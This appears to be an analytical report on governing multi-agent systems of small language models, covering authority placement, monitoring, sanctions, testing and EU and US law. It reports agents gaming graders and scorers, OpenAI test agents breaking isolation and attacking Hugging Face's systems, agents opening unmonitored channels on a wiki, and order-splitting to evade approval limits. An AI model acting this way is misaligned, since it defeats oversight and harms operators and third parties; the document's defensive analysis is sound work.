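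The idea has two well-known forerunners. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. He expected it to be strongest on problems that can be split into parts and solved in parallel. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that very advanced capabilities are more likely to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues build on Drexler's work and ask what the safety implications are if nobody designs the combination and it develops through ordinary trade between agents.

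The argument starts from the uneven skills of single agents. In 2025 a model could reason at the level of a doctoral student on some hard problems and fail at easy ones, and most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The general point may still hold, but models have quickly become able to complete longer tasks. By May 2026 the nonprofit METR, which tracks the length of tasks models can complete half the time, put one model at 16 hours or more.

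The next premise is that agents have complementary skills, because developers give them different tools and build different programs around them. In the paper's example, a group produces a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary. The group can do something that no member can, but only because each member lacks the others' tools. A single agent with search, a document reader and a code interpreter could attempt the whole report, so the example is not enough to support the hypothesis. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a single agent with the same tools as the team completed some of the financial tasks, so the centralized team's advantage was a large gain in performance rather than a new kind of ability.

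Another premise is that frontier models cost too much for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper models that are good enough, and a market of specialists develops. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper. This part of the argument is the closest to the case for small models, and it has the same weakness, because a patchwork made only of small models would lack the ability to plan and write code.

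The agents must also be able to find and use one another's skills. Shared standards make this easier, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. The authors concede that if connecting agents remains costly, the network will stay sparse and general capability will come later. Anthropic's researchers give another reason for doubt. They find that agents work well together when one treats another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. That favours patchworks with an orchestrator over ones that form by themselves.

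Finally, the combined skills have to be broad enough. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. They propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member could solve alone, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The second sign is easier to measure but proves little alone, since a busy cluster may be doing nothing useful. Activity is even weaker evidence. The agents on Moltbook rarely reply to one another, yet in early 2026 the economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by Ramos in *Emergent Behavior*, reacted to them by declaring that the emerging superintelligence "isn't a machine, as widely predicted, but a network".

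A network that can hire human experts for whatever it lacks would easily pass the test, which the authors admit arguably makes the idea trivial. They would count such a network as a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense, and only if the agents set the objectives and people do narrow tasks.

The most serious objection to the patchwork hypothesis is that a single model may become general before a network does. Each improvement in single models fills gaps that other agents would otherwise fill, and on most of the tasks that Kim and colleagues tested, adding agents to a capable model helped little or made results worse. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes the reverse order, in which agents that are already general combine into groups such as fully automated corporations. It also leaves open how much intelligence a group of identical models can gain. The patchwork hypothesis depends on differences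 between agents, but models from different developers share many of their errors, so they may differ less than the number of products suggests. The possibility is worth monitoring, but present evidence doesn't show that a network is likely to become general first.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The closest account by outsiders is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts.

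OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a software repository, and some found they could leave messages there. From 8 to 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

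The group developed a structure that nobody had assigned. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of them. The agents adopted conventions for claiming work and for asking others to stop. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to gain information for what they called the "collective". METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

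By List's conditions, this is a better candidate for group agency than most. The group had a lasting goal that passed from one member to another, a shared store of information, and the means to act. The agents also shared a serious mistaken belief. They had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. Much of their later work, including the attack, went into defeating this check, which OpenAI had not switched on. More than a thousand agents communicated freely without correcting the mistake, probably because they had all drawn it from the same paper about the benchmark and had nothing independent to compare it with.

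Here too, the traits of the individual agents may explain the group's behaviour. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown has since said the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to pursue objectives together. Agents with that training, an impossible task and a place to write would plausibly start to cooperate without any group mind. The group also depended on particular members. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack,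 and activity then fell sharply. METR could not establish why they stopped.

Many agents in the incident were looking for ways to cheat before they found one another, and the transcripts show that those that joined the attack recognised it as outside their task. The incident is therefore not a case of good components adding up to a bad system. The connections between the agents changed the scale. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

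The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it may have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the agents' activities were. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not determine how much of their coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

### A cheat in a shared library

The other case of 2026 involved channels that the agents were allowed to use. In September, Google DeepMind researchers published a study, described in two press reports, of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a formal language that a program can check. They could use a public board, direct messages and a shared library. The system automatically added every proof that the grader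 accepted to the library. The agents' instructions prohibited cheating and threatened them with zero credit if they cheated.

In about an hour the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. Other agents came across these proofs in the library, worked out the method and reused it, and within half an hour the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Both the cheating and the resistance to it arose without human intervention, as The Indian Express also reports. The behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

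The agents divided as follows:

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated and dismissed the rules | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Opposed the cheating | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

This case bears much more directly on whether good components make a good system. Of the 100 agents, 86 did not cheat, but 34 of the 71 accepted results, or 48%, were false. The experiment's rules turned a minority's behaviour into the group's output. Only the first accepted proof of each problem counted, so a quick fraudulent proof displaced a slower honest attempt, and other agents then received the fraudulent proof through the library as if it were good work. The same rules also put pressure on the honest agents. Some of those that gave in had seen others cheat without consequences and concluded that the threat was a bluff.

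The open channels also made resistance possible. Agents that inspected the library discovered the false proofs, warned others on the board and in messages, organised a boycott and filed complaints. The complaints went to an address that nobody checked until the run was over. Nearly a quarter of the agents opposed the fraud, but none of them had the authority to reject a proof, so it went on until no problems were left. The researchers therefore propose formal rules and graduated sanctions for such groups rather than cutting off communication.

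### What carries over to small models

Both cases involved models far more capable than the small ones considered here, so applying them to small models is an inference, and a stronger one for some behaviours than for others. The discursive dilemma applies fully to small models because it results from the rule for counting votes.

Conformity probably carries over in part to groups of small models. In De Marzo's experiment, more capable models generally maintained agreement in larger groups, which suggests that a large population of small models might stay divided. But the smallest model with a reported limit on group size had 70 billion parameters. Tests of small models point the other way. Copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave more similar answers after debating, and simulated populations based on several small models gradually became certain of false claims.

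A system made only of small models is much less likely to mount an organised campaign like the one against Hugging Face. That campaign required agents to plan over several days, delegate work and understand terse messages from strangers, and small models plan poorly and lose track of long contexts. An operator shouldn't count on these limits if even one component is a larger model, because it might do the planning and give the small ones simpler jobs.

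Spreading a cheat takes far less ability than opposing one. Suppose one invoice checker falsely reports that the supplier register is unavailable, and the orchestrator lets the invoice through. If the system saves accepted cases as examples for the other checkers, they may learn to do the same. Any small model that can copy a pattern can spread the cheat, but to oppose it, a component has to notice that an accepted answer is wrong and work out why. A system of small models might therefore reproduce the cheating in DeepMind's study without the resistance. An operator can test this by planting a harmless shortcut among the shared examples, then counting how many components copy it and how many report it.

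## Where to place authority and checks inside the system

In DeepMind's experiment, 24 agents opposed the false proofs, but only the grader could decide which problems counted as solved. Authority inside a system is the power to approve, stop or reverse an action. An operator can give that power to a component, an ordinary program or a person, regardless of how messages are routed between them. For example, the orchestrator in the invoice system can carry every message and still be unable to pay if the payment program also requires an approval that only the bank checker can issue.

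### Three placements

A central coordinator reads the checkers' findings and decides whether to pay. It stops a payment by withholding the instruction, and it can reverse a decision fairly easily because the record of all decisions is in one place. If the coordinator crashes, the system pays nothing, which is inconvenient but safe. A coordinator that keeps running and decides badly is more dangerous, because every invoice passes through it and the checkers cannot overrule it. A backup coordinator helps with crashes, but if the original was only slow, both may order the same payment, so the payment program should refuse to pay any invoice number twice.

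The operator can instead give each component rules to apply to its own work. The order checker approves an invoice only if it matches the purchase order, the bank checker only if the account is in the register, and the payment component pays once it has every approval. Any component can stop an invoice by withholding its approval, so if one check breaks, the others still apply. But if each of four components wrongly holds 2% of good invoices, together they hold about 8%. Mistakes are also harder to reverse, because the component that detects one has to notify every other component that relied on it. When the operator changes a rule, the system follows two versions until every component has the new one. If a rule is wrong, every component that has a copy repeats the mistake.

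A mixed design leaves routine decisions to the components and sends exceptions to a coordinator or a clerk. A sensible version lets any component stop a payment but lets only the coordinator release a stopped payment, since a late payment usually costs less than a wrong one. If the coordinator fails, routine invoices continue and exceptions wait. The weak point is the rule that defines an exception. Suppose the components escalate only the cases they are unsure about, and they misread the account number on 50 of 1,000 invoices. If they are unsure about 35 of the 50, the other 15 go through unreviewed.

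### Two comparisons of governance structures

*Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee, 2025) compared these placements on 50 questions about Wikipedia articles. Three agents worked in sequence: one classified the question, one retrieved text and drafted an answer, and one summarized it. In the centralized version, a single check assessed the final answer. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own output and tried again if the output failed. The hybrid version skipped checks when confidence in the retrieved text was high. A language model then scored the results from 0 to 1.

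| Placement | Helpfulness | Task completion | Relevance | Transparency | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 22.0 |
| Distributed | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 102.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 20.9 |

Checking every step took almost five times as long and hardly changed the quality of the answers. The one clear gain was in transparency, meaning how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools. In their own comparison of the designs, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee had rated centralized control higher on transparency because it keeps the whole trail of decisions in one place. Both views can be right because they use "transparency" in different senses, but an auditor looking for the source of an error needs the trail more than well-written explanations.

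The paper also concludes that distributed control is safer, but the experiment does not show this because it included no faulty component, no hostile input and no action that could do harm. The paper does not name the language model either, so readers cannot tell whether the result applies to small models.

Fei, Guo and Xiao made a wider comparison in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (April 2026), using seven designs modelled on historical governments and a single agent as a baseline. The Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol designs pass work along a chain of specialized stages. In the Tang design, one reviewer can send a plan back for revision before six "ministries" carry it out in parallel. The US Federal design has five review gates, and a rejection at any of them ends the task. In the Edo design, an orchestrator gives work to four autonomous units, and in the Athenian design, seven agents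 vote on a proposal.

The researchers tested three commercial models, none known to have fewer than ten billion parameters. PinchBench has 23 short tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars, and ClaweBench has 104 longer ones. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Design | PinchBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClaweBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
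|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 |
| Soviet | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | 55.5 | 23.6 |
| Mongol | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Tang | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| US Federal | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
| Edo | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
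| Athens | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

Fei and colleagues conclude that the governance structure largely determines performance, with a gap of more than 57 points between the best and worst institutions on the same model. For MiniMax, that gap counts the single agent as an institution, and among the seven actual institutions it is 45 points. The model mattered much more than the structure on ClaweBench's longer tasks, where the gaps were 8 to 12 points and replacing Gemini with Kimi raised the average by 31. The designs differ in their prompts and number of agents as well as in who holds authority, and the study appears to have run each combination only once.

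If the reviewer approves each revised plan with probability $s$, approval takes $1/s$ attempts on average, which is 1.25 attempts at 80% and 20 at 5%. With MiniMax, the Tang design finished in about six steps per task. With Kimi, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. Small models will probably fail to get approval more often, because they are worse at following a reviewer's instructions.

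Endless rejection doesn't explain all the failures. With Gemini, the Tang design also used about six steps per task and still scored only 27.2%, possibly because all six ministries had to succeed. If each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six succeed only 53% of the time.

If each of the five gates in the US Federal design wrongly rejects 10% of the good work that reaches it, only 59% of good work gets through all five. Such a design makes sense only where a bad result is far worse than a missing one.

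Fei and colleagues' software includes an optional program that counts rejections and eventually forces an approval. That may be acceptable for a draft email, but for a payment the program should hold the invoice and call a clerk.

A system can also include a monitor, an agent that reads the record after each step and can issue a warning or force a decision. Only the Qin-Han and Edo designs had one. Qin-Han beat the single agent in all six comparisons, so a monitor is worth testing, but the study did not run the same design with and without one.

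### What each instrument prevents, and what it costs

A fixed message format makes agents less likely to misunderstand each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes an imaginary power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean that the fault is fixed and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout. A format with a separate field for the load the substation can carry would make this mistake much less likely.

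A strict format also limits what a hostile email can pass along, because a field that accepts only an account number cannot carry an instruction. But the format loses any information that doesn't fit. A checker that can report only "match" or "no match" cannot report that the page looks altered, so the format needs a third option that sends the case to a person.

Narrow permissions limit what a faulty or manipulated component can do, but they fail if that component can cause another to act for it. The email reader cannot make payments, but it can send the orchestrator a message that a supplier has changed banks, and the orchestrator can order the payment. The payment program should therefore take account numbers only from the supplier register, and no component that reads incoming email should be able to change the register. Dividing permissions this finely requires more components and handovers,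 and each handover can lose information.

A record of the messages between components lets the operator trace an error to its source and find everything that relied on it. Each entry needs the sender, the recipient, the text, the time, the model version and the earlier messages the sender had read. An ordinary program should write the record, because a component might leave out its own mistakes. Storage is cheap, since 10,000 invoices, at 26 model calls per invoice and 2,000 tokens per call, produce 520 million tokens, or about two gigabytes of text. Reading the record costs more, and the firm also has to protect the private data in it. Reid and colleagues add that an agent's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its action, so explanations in the record are weaker evidence than the actions themselves.

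Spending limits cap the damage from errors that nobody has noticed yet. If the system can pay at most $20,000 a day and a wrong payment can go unnoticed for 30 days, the firm can lose up to $600,000. A limit on single payments is easy to evade. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, one agent must keep products in stock and another must keep cash available. The cash agent requires the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

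The limit should therefore apply to the total paid to each supplier each day, even when several components act at once. If $8,000 of the day's allowance remains and three components check the balance at the same moment, each may pay $8,000. To prevent this, the program that keeps the total has to reserve the money before it allows a payment. The drawback is that some legitimate payments wait until the next day.

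Isolation cuts off a component that keeps failing. Suppose a program checks 20 outputs from each component every day and suspends any component with three or more errors. A component that is wrong 30% of the time has a 96% chance of being suspended on the first day. A healthy component with an error rate of 2% has a 0.7% chance of being suspended each day, so a system of 100 healthy components would have about five false suspensions a week. Suspending a component also doesn't remove the messages it has already sent, and replacing it with a copy of the same model won't help if the model causes the errors.

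Rollback returns the system to an earlier state. If a component enters a wrong account number in the register on Monday and a clerk notices on Thursday, the firm can use the record to find which invoices relied on that number. A program can restore the register and repeat the checks on unpaid invoices, but it cannot recall money that has left the bank. Irreversible steps should therefore come last, and a delay before them helps. If approved payments wait 24 hours, the firm can cancel a payment when it finds an error in that time. The drawbacks are slower payments and some repeated work.

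### Sampling, and actions that need a gate

An operator who cannot read every message can review a random sample. If a reviewer reads a share $s$ of all messages and always recognizes the fault, the chance of catching a fault that appears in $m$ messages is

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

Reviewing 2% of messages catches a fault in a single message 2% of the time. If the fault recurs in 50 messages, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 64%, and it must appear in 149 messages for the chance to reach 95%. If the reviewer recognizes only 80% of faults, the chance of catching one that appears in 50 messages drops to 55%.

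Sampling therefore works for frequent, repairable faults, such as a checker that keeps misreading one supplier's layout. It offers almost no protection against a single payment of $200,000 to a forged account. The sample will miss the payment message 98% of the time, and even when it includes the message, the reviewer may read it after the money has gone.

Rare and irreversible actions need a gate that blocks them until a person or a reliable program approves them. The gate has to be selective. Suppose a firm makes 5,000 payments a month, 60 of them to new or changed accounts, and a clerk needs five minutes to check each one. Checking the 60 takes five hours, while checking all 5,000 takes about 417. A clerk who had to check them all would probably soon start approving payments without reading them. The firm can instead gate the 60, check a sample of the rest, and gate payments with other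 warning signs, such as unusual amounts, as it discovers them.

### The shared environment

Checking messages is not enough if information can also travel in other ways. HCR Law's *When The AI Ghosts Start Talking To Each Other* (2026) warns that a firm may believe its AI systems are separate when they exchange information through shared databases and workflows. In the invoice system, the comments field of the supplier register, shared files, saved examples and error logs are all channels if one component can write to them and another can read them.

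These places matter because they let a discovery outlast the component that made it. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the agent swarms of 2026, baronca observes that the agents needed no commander with a complete view of the operation, because a shared message board made each agent's local discoveries available to the others. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* compares regulatory assessment of one model at a time to the supervision of individual banks before the financial crisis, which overlooked the links between banks.

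The comparison is useful if it draws attention to the links between components, which an operator can inspect. One way to inspect them is to put a unique, harmless phrase into one component's context and search for it in the input of every other component. If the phrase appears somewhere the topology provides no route to, the system has an unplanned channel.

### Open channels or closed ones

DeepMind's researchers argue that agents should have open, monitored channels, because denying them legitimate ones "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels" (quoted in The Indian Express). Some evidence supports this. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts for one another on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed only to read the web. The honest agents in DeepMind's own experiment also depended on open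 channels to find the false proofs and warn others.

The case against open channels is that the same library also spread the fraud. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents produced 34 false results in 27 minutes. At about one every 48 seconds, that is too fast for a person who reads complaints once an hour. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) adds that some agents saved the technique in their own files, so deleting the proofs from the library would not have removed it. A closed system might have confined the trick to the agent that found it. Running the same agents on the same problems with the channels closed would show how much difference closing them makes.

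An operator can give auditors immediate access to each new entry and let other workers see it only after a stricter check. The grader in the experiment looked for forbidden keywords, compared the code with the original and confirmed that it compiled. As Kumari explains, it did not fully check whether a proof established the intended statement, and agents got past it by redefining mathematical symbols until the problem became trivial. Checking for such redefinitions before publication would have stopped this trick from spreading through the library, but it would also have delayed honest results.

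The argument for restricting what workers can read is probably stronger when the workers are small models, because small models can copy a cheat more easily than they can recognize one and are less likely to invent a hidden channel.

### Institutions borrowed from people

DeepMind's researchers also propose graduated sanctions and collective-choice rules. Both ideas come from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how fishers, farmers and herders manage shared resources without a central owner. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she found that lasting arrangements usually let the people affected help change the rules and had monitors who answered to the users. Penalties began small and grew with repeated or serious violations.

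In the invoice system, a program might withdraw a component's latest entry and review its other work after a first violation. After a second, the program could stop the component from adding examples to the shared library, and after a third it would isolate the component. This avoids shutting down a useful component over one mistake. It could also make enforcement credible, since some agents in DeepMind's experiment started cheating after seeing others go unpunished.

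Ostrom's fishers, however, remembered past penalties and had a livelihood to protect. A component that keeps no memory between calls can't learn from a sanction, so the sanction works only by limiting what the component can do. Even an agent that has memory and tries to raise its score may gain by cheating if detection is rare. If 2% of cheating is detected, the penalty has to exceed 49 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. Improving detection is usually more practical than imposing such a large penalty.

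Letting components vote on rules is also risky, because copies of one model may all vote for the same bad rule. It seems safer to let components propose rules and report violations, and let the firm decide which rules to adopt.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate arrangement, the sandbox economy, in which agents trade with one another inside a marketplace. It classifies such economies by whether they were designed or emerged spontaneously, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily their transactions affect the human economy. If agents trade credits that buy only computing time, a crash in the price of credits does limited damage outside the marketplace, but the damage spreads further if agents can exchange the credits for dollars. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable economy to emerge spontaneously unless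 people design something else. A firm that owns all its components can build a closed economy, and might auction scarce computing time among its checkers.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which has some of the same authors, adds audits and managed reputations to this design. Like credibility scores, reputations work badly when results become known late. An agent can also earn a good reputation by handling 200 small orders honestly and then cheat on a large one. Requiring a deposit larger than the possible gain would deter this, but it ties up money and works only if someone detects the fraud before the deposit is returned.

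Another proposal, from Ruan's *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), divides power among the agents so that no single agent plans an action, carries it out and judges the result. One branch sets the rules, another does the work within them, and an independent branch verifies the work before the system releases a result or does anything irreversible. For invoices, the finance department could write the payment rules, the payment component could execute them, and a verifier that can neither pay nor change the rules could approve each transfer. Accountants have long separated duties this way to make fraud harder.

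The principle is sound, but there is little evidence for this version of it. Ruan's paper is an unreviewed working paper from the NetX Foundation, and its design relies on the foundation's own blockchain and token. Its case study of cross-border payments illustrates the design but does not test it. A blockchain may help rival firms keep a common record when they don't trust one another, but a single firm can separate permissions with ordinary access controls. Separating permissions also doesn't guarantee that components judge independently. If the payment component and the verifier run on the same small model, both may accept the same forgery.

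### Testing the whole before deployment

Reid and colleagues write for organizations that control all their agents, as the firm controls the invoice system. They identify six ways a group of agents can fail and illustrate each with an invented case. Their report offers guidance and does not include experiments on models of any particular size. They focus on unreliable agents more than deceptive ones, which suits small models. The last column of the table applies their list to the invoice system.

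| Failure | Reid and colleagues' example | A test for the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | An agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and others buy materials and hire trucks | Plant a wrong total and follow it |
| Failed communication | "Stable" means two things to two agents | Send an ambiguous status, such as "cleared" |
| Monoculture | Five fraud detectors share a base model and miss the same scheme | Give every checker the same forged layout |
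| Conformity | A panel adopts the plan of its most assertive member | Have one checker report a false finding confidently |
| Poor models of other agents | One agent raises prices while another orders stock for the old prices | Give one component a fact that another needs, and see whether they share it |
| Conflicting goals | An agent splits orders to avoid an approval limit | Reward one component for speed and another for caution |

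The order-splitting case shows why testing each component separately isn't enough. Tested alone, the stock agent orders the right quantity, and the cash agent sends every order above $10,000 for approval. Both pass, and the evasion appears only when the stock agent has to work under the cash agent's rule. Reid and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour depends on its message history, so it may act differently after several rounds of interaction than on a single test prompt.

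They recommend four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real consequences. In the first, the real components work in a simplified simulated environment, with the same prompts, tools and memory as in deployment, because small changes can alter how the group behaves. The second is a sandbox with realistic conditions but no connection to the outside world. For invoices, it could use last year's documents and an imitation of the bank's payment interface. The third is a pilot that handles a limited number of real cases under close supervision, and the fourth is full deployment with continued monitoring.

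Normal runs are a poor way to find rare failures. A failure that happens on average once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately create difficult conditions, finds such failures sooner. The sandbox is also a good place to compare placements of authority under faults, which neither of the two comparative studies did. Testers can block the coordinator's messages, give one component an outdated rule, or forge an invoice. They should then measure how much money goes to the wrong accounts, how long the system takes to stop, and how many valid invoices it holds.

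Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and real use. If 2 of 1,000 simulated invoices go wrong and the factor is 5, the firm should plan for failures on 1% of real invoices. The choice of factor is a judgement. The method doesn't work when a simulation shows no failures, because zero times any factor is zero. The operator should then start from the highest failure rate consistent with the test results. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that rate is about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a factor of 5 raises it to 1.5%.

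A pilot can also give false reassurance, because the extra supervision may hide problems that return when people supervise less. The firm should count every correction a clerk makes and work out what the system would have done without it. If a language model reads the logs for signs of trouble, people need to check a sample of its judgements, and repeat the check whenever the system or that model changes.

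Reid and colleagues say that any agent needs testing again after a software update, but their argument implies that the whole system does too. A new version of the bank checker may pass every test by itself and still phrase its findings in a way that the orchestrator misreads, so the firm should run the whole system through the sandbox again before the new version handles real payments.

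## Who answers for the system in law

The law may require a firm to test its invoice system as a whole, or leave this as good practice, depending on whether it regulates models or systems. Rules for models cover the trained network and bind the company that developed it, while rules for systems also cover the interface, tools and purpose, and bind whoever builds or uses the whole system. The difference matters a great deal when a system contains many small models, because each model may look harmless even though the system pays invoices or rejects job applicants.

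### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both AI models and AI systems. The European Commission explains in its published answers on the Act that a model is a component and becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many systems. The Act has no separate category for AI agents because its definitions of model and system already cover them.

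A provider is a company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. If the firm builds the invoice system for itself, it is both its provider and its deployer, while the developer of the underlying model remains the model's provider. A vendor that rents out a fraud checker is the checker's provider, and the checker may count as a separate AI system.

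| Role | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same dates |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, logs, human oversight, registration | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems inside products |
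| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs | Same dates |
| Provider or deployer of a system that talks to people or generates content | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and label certain content | 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for. An annex to the Act lists sensitive areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Paying suppliers is not among them, so the duties do not apply to the invoice system. If the firm rearranged the same components to rank job applicants, the duties would apply in full, whatever the size of the models. When the Commission drafted the law, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

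These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley says the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Leaseurope, a trade association, lists the new dates for high-risk systems. The transparency duties kept their original date, according to Cobalt, another law firm. For about the next year, the EU will have rules in effect for models but not for most high-risk systems.

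The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, a body within the Commission, sole authority over a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with some exceptions. Otherwise, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the system. A firm that combines small models from three developers will therefore usually answer to its national authority, which has no power over the three models. If a failure arises from how two of the models interact, the AI Office and the national authority will have to share information.

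### Adding up fourteen small models

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating that number:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

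$$C \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

A model trained with $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations is above $10^{23}$, the level at which the European Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. Its developer therefore has the basic duties, but can skip most of the documentation if it releases the model under a free and open licence. The model's training compute is about one-fourteenth of the $10^{25}$ threshold for systemic risk. Fourteen different models of this size add up to $1.008 \times 10^{25}$, just above that threshold.

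| Rule | Threshold in operations | 8-billion-parameter models needed, if the law added them up |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | $10^{23}$ | 1 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | 14 |
| California, frontier model | $10^{26}$ | 139 |
| New York, frontier model | $10^{26}$ | 139 |

None of these laws adds together the training compute of all the models in a system. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the compute total for a single model, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same pattern. Both laws regulate companies that develop frontier models and impose few requirements on a firm that connects small ones.

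Even if a law did add up the training computation of all the models in a system, the total would grow only when the operator added separately trained models. A hundred checkers running on one 8-billion-parameter model share a single training run, so their total is still $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The computation the checkers use when they run would not count towards it.

The guidelines do add up the compute behind several models when a developer merges them into one, for example by averaging their weights (the trained parameters). Averaging the weights of fourteen separately trained 8-billion-parameter models would produce one 8-billion-parameter model above the threshold, while connecting the same fourteen by messages would leave each of them below it. This contrast is partly theoretical, because averaging generally works only for models that descend from the same base, but it still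 shows that total compute is a poor guide to what the merged model can do. The developer could argue that the merged model is far less capable than the most advanced models, but would have to supply the evidence.

Fine-tuning almost never makes a firm the provider of a model. Under the Commission's test, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that threshold is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or training on about 5 trillion tokens. Belcak and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples. At 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them takes about $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about 1/50,000 of the threshold. A firm is more likely to become a provider by accident, because the Commission also treats a firm as the model's provider if it builds the model into a system in the EU after the developer has clearly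 excluded that market.

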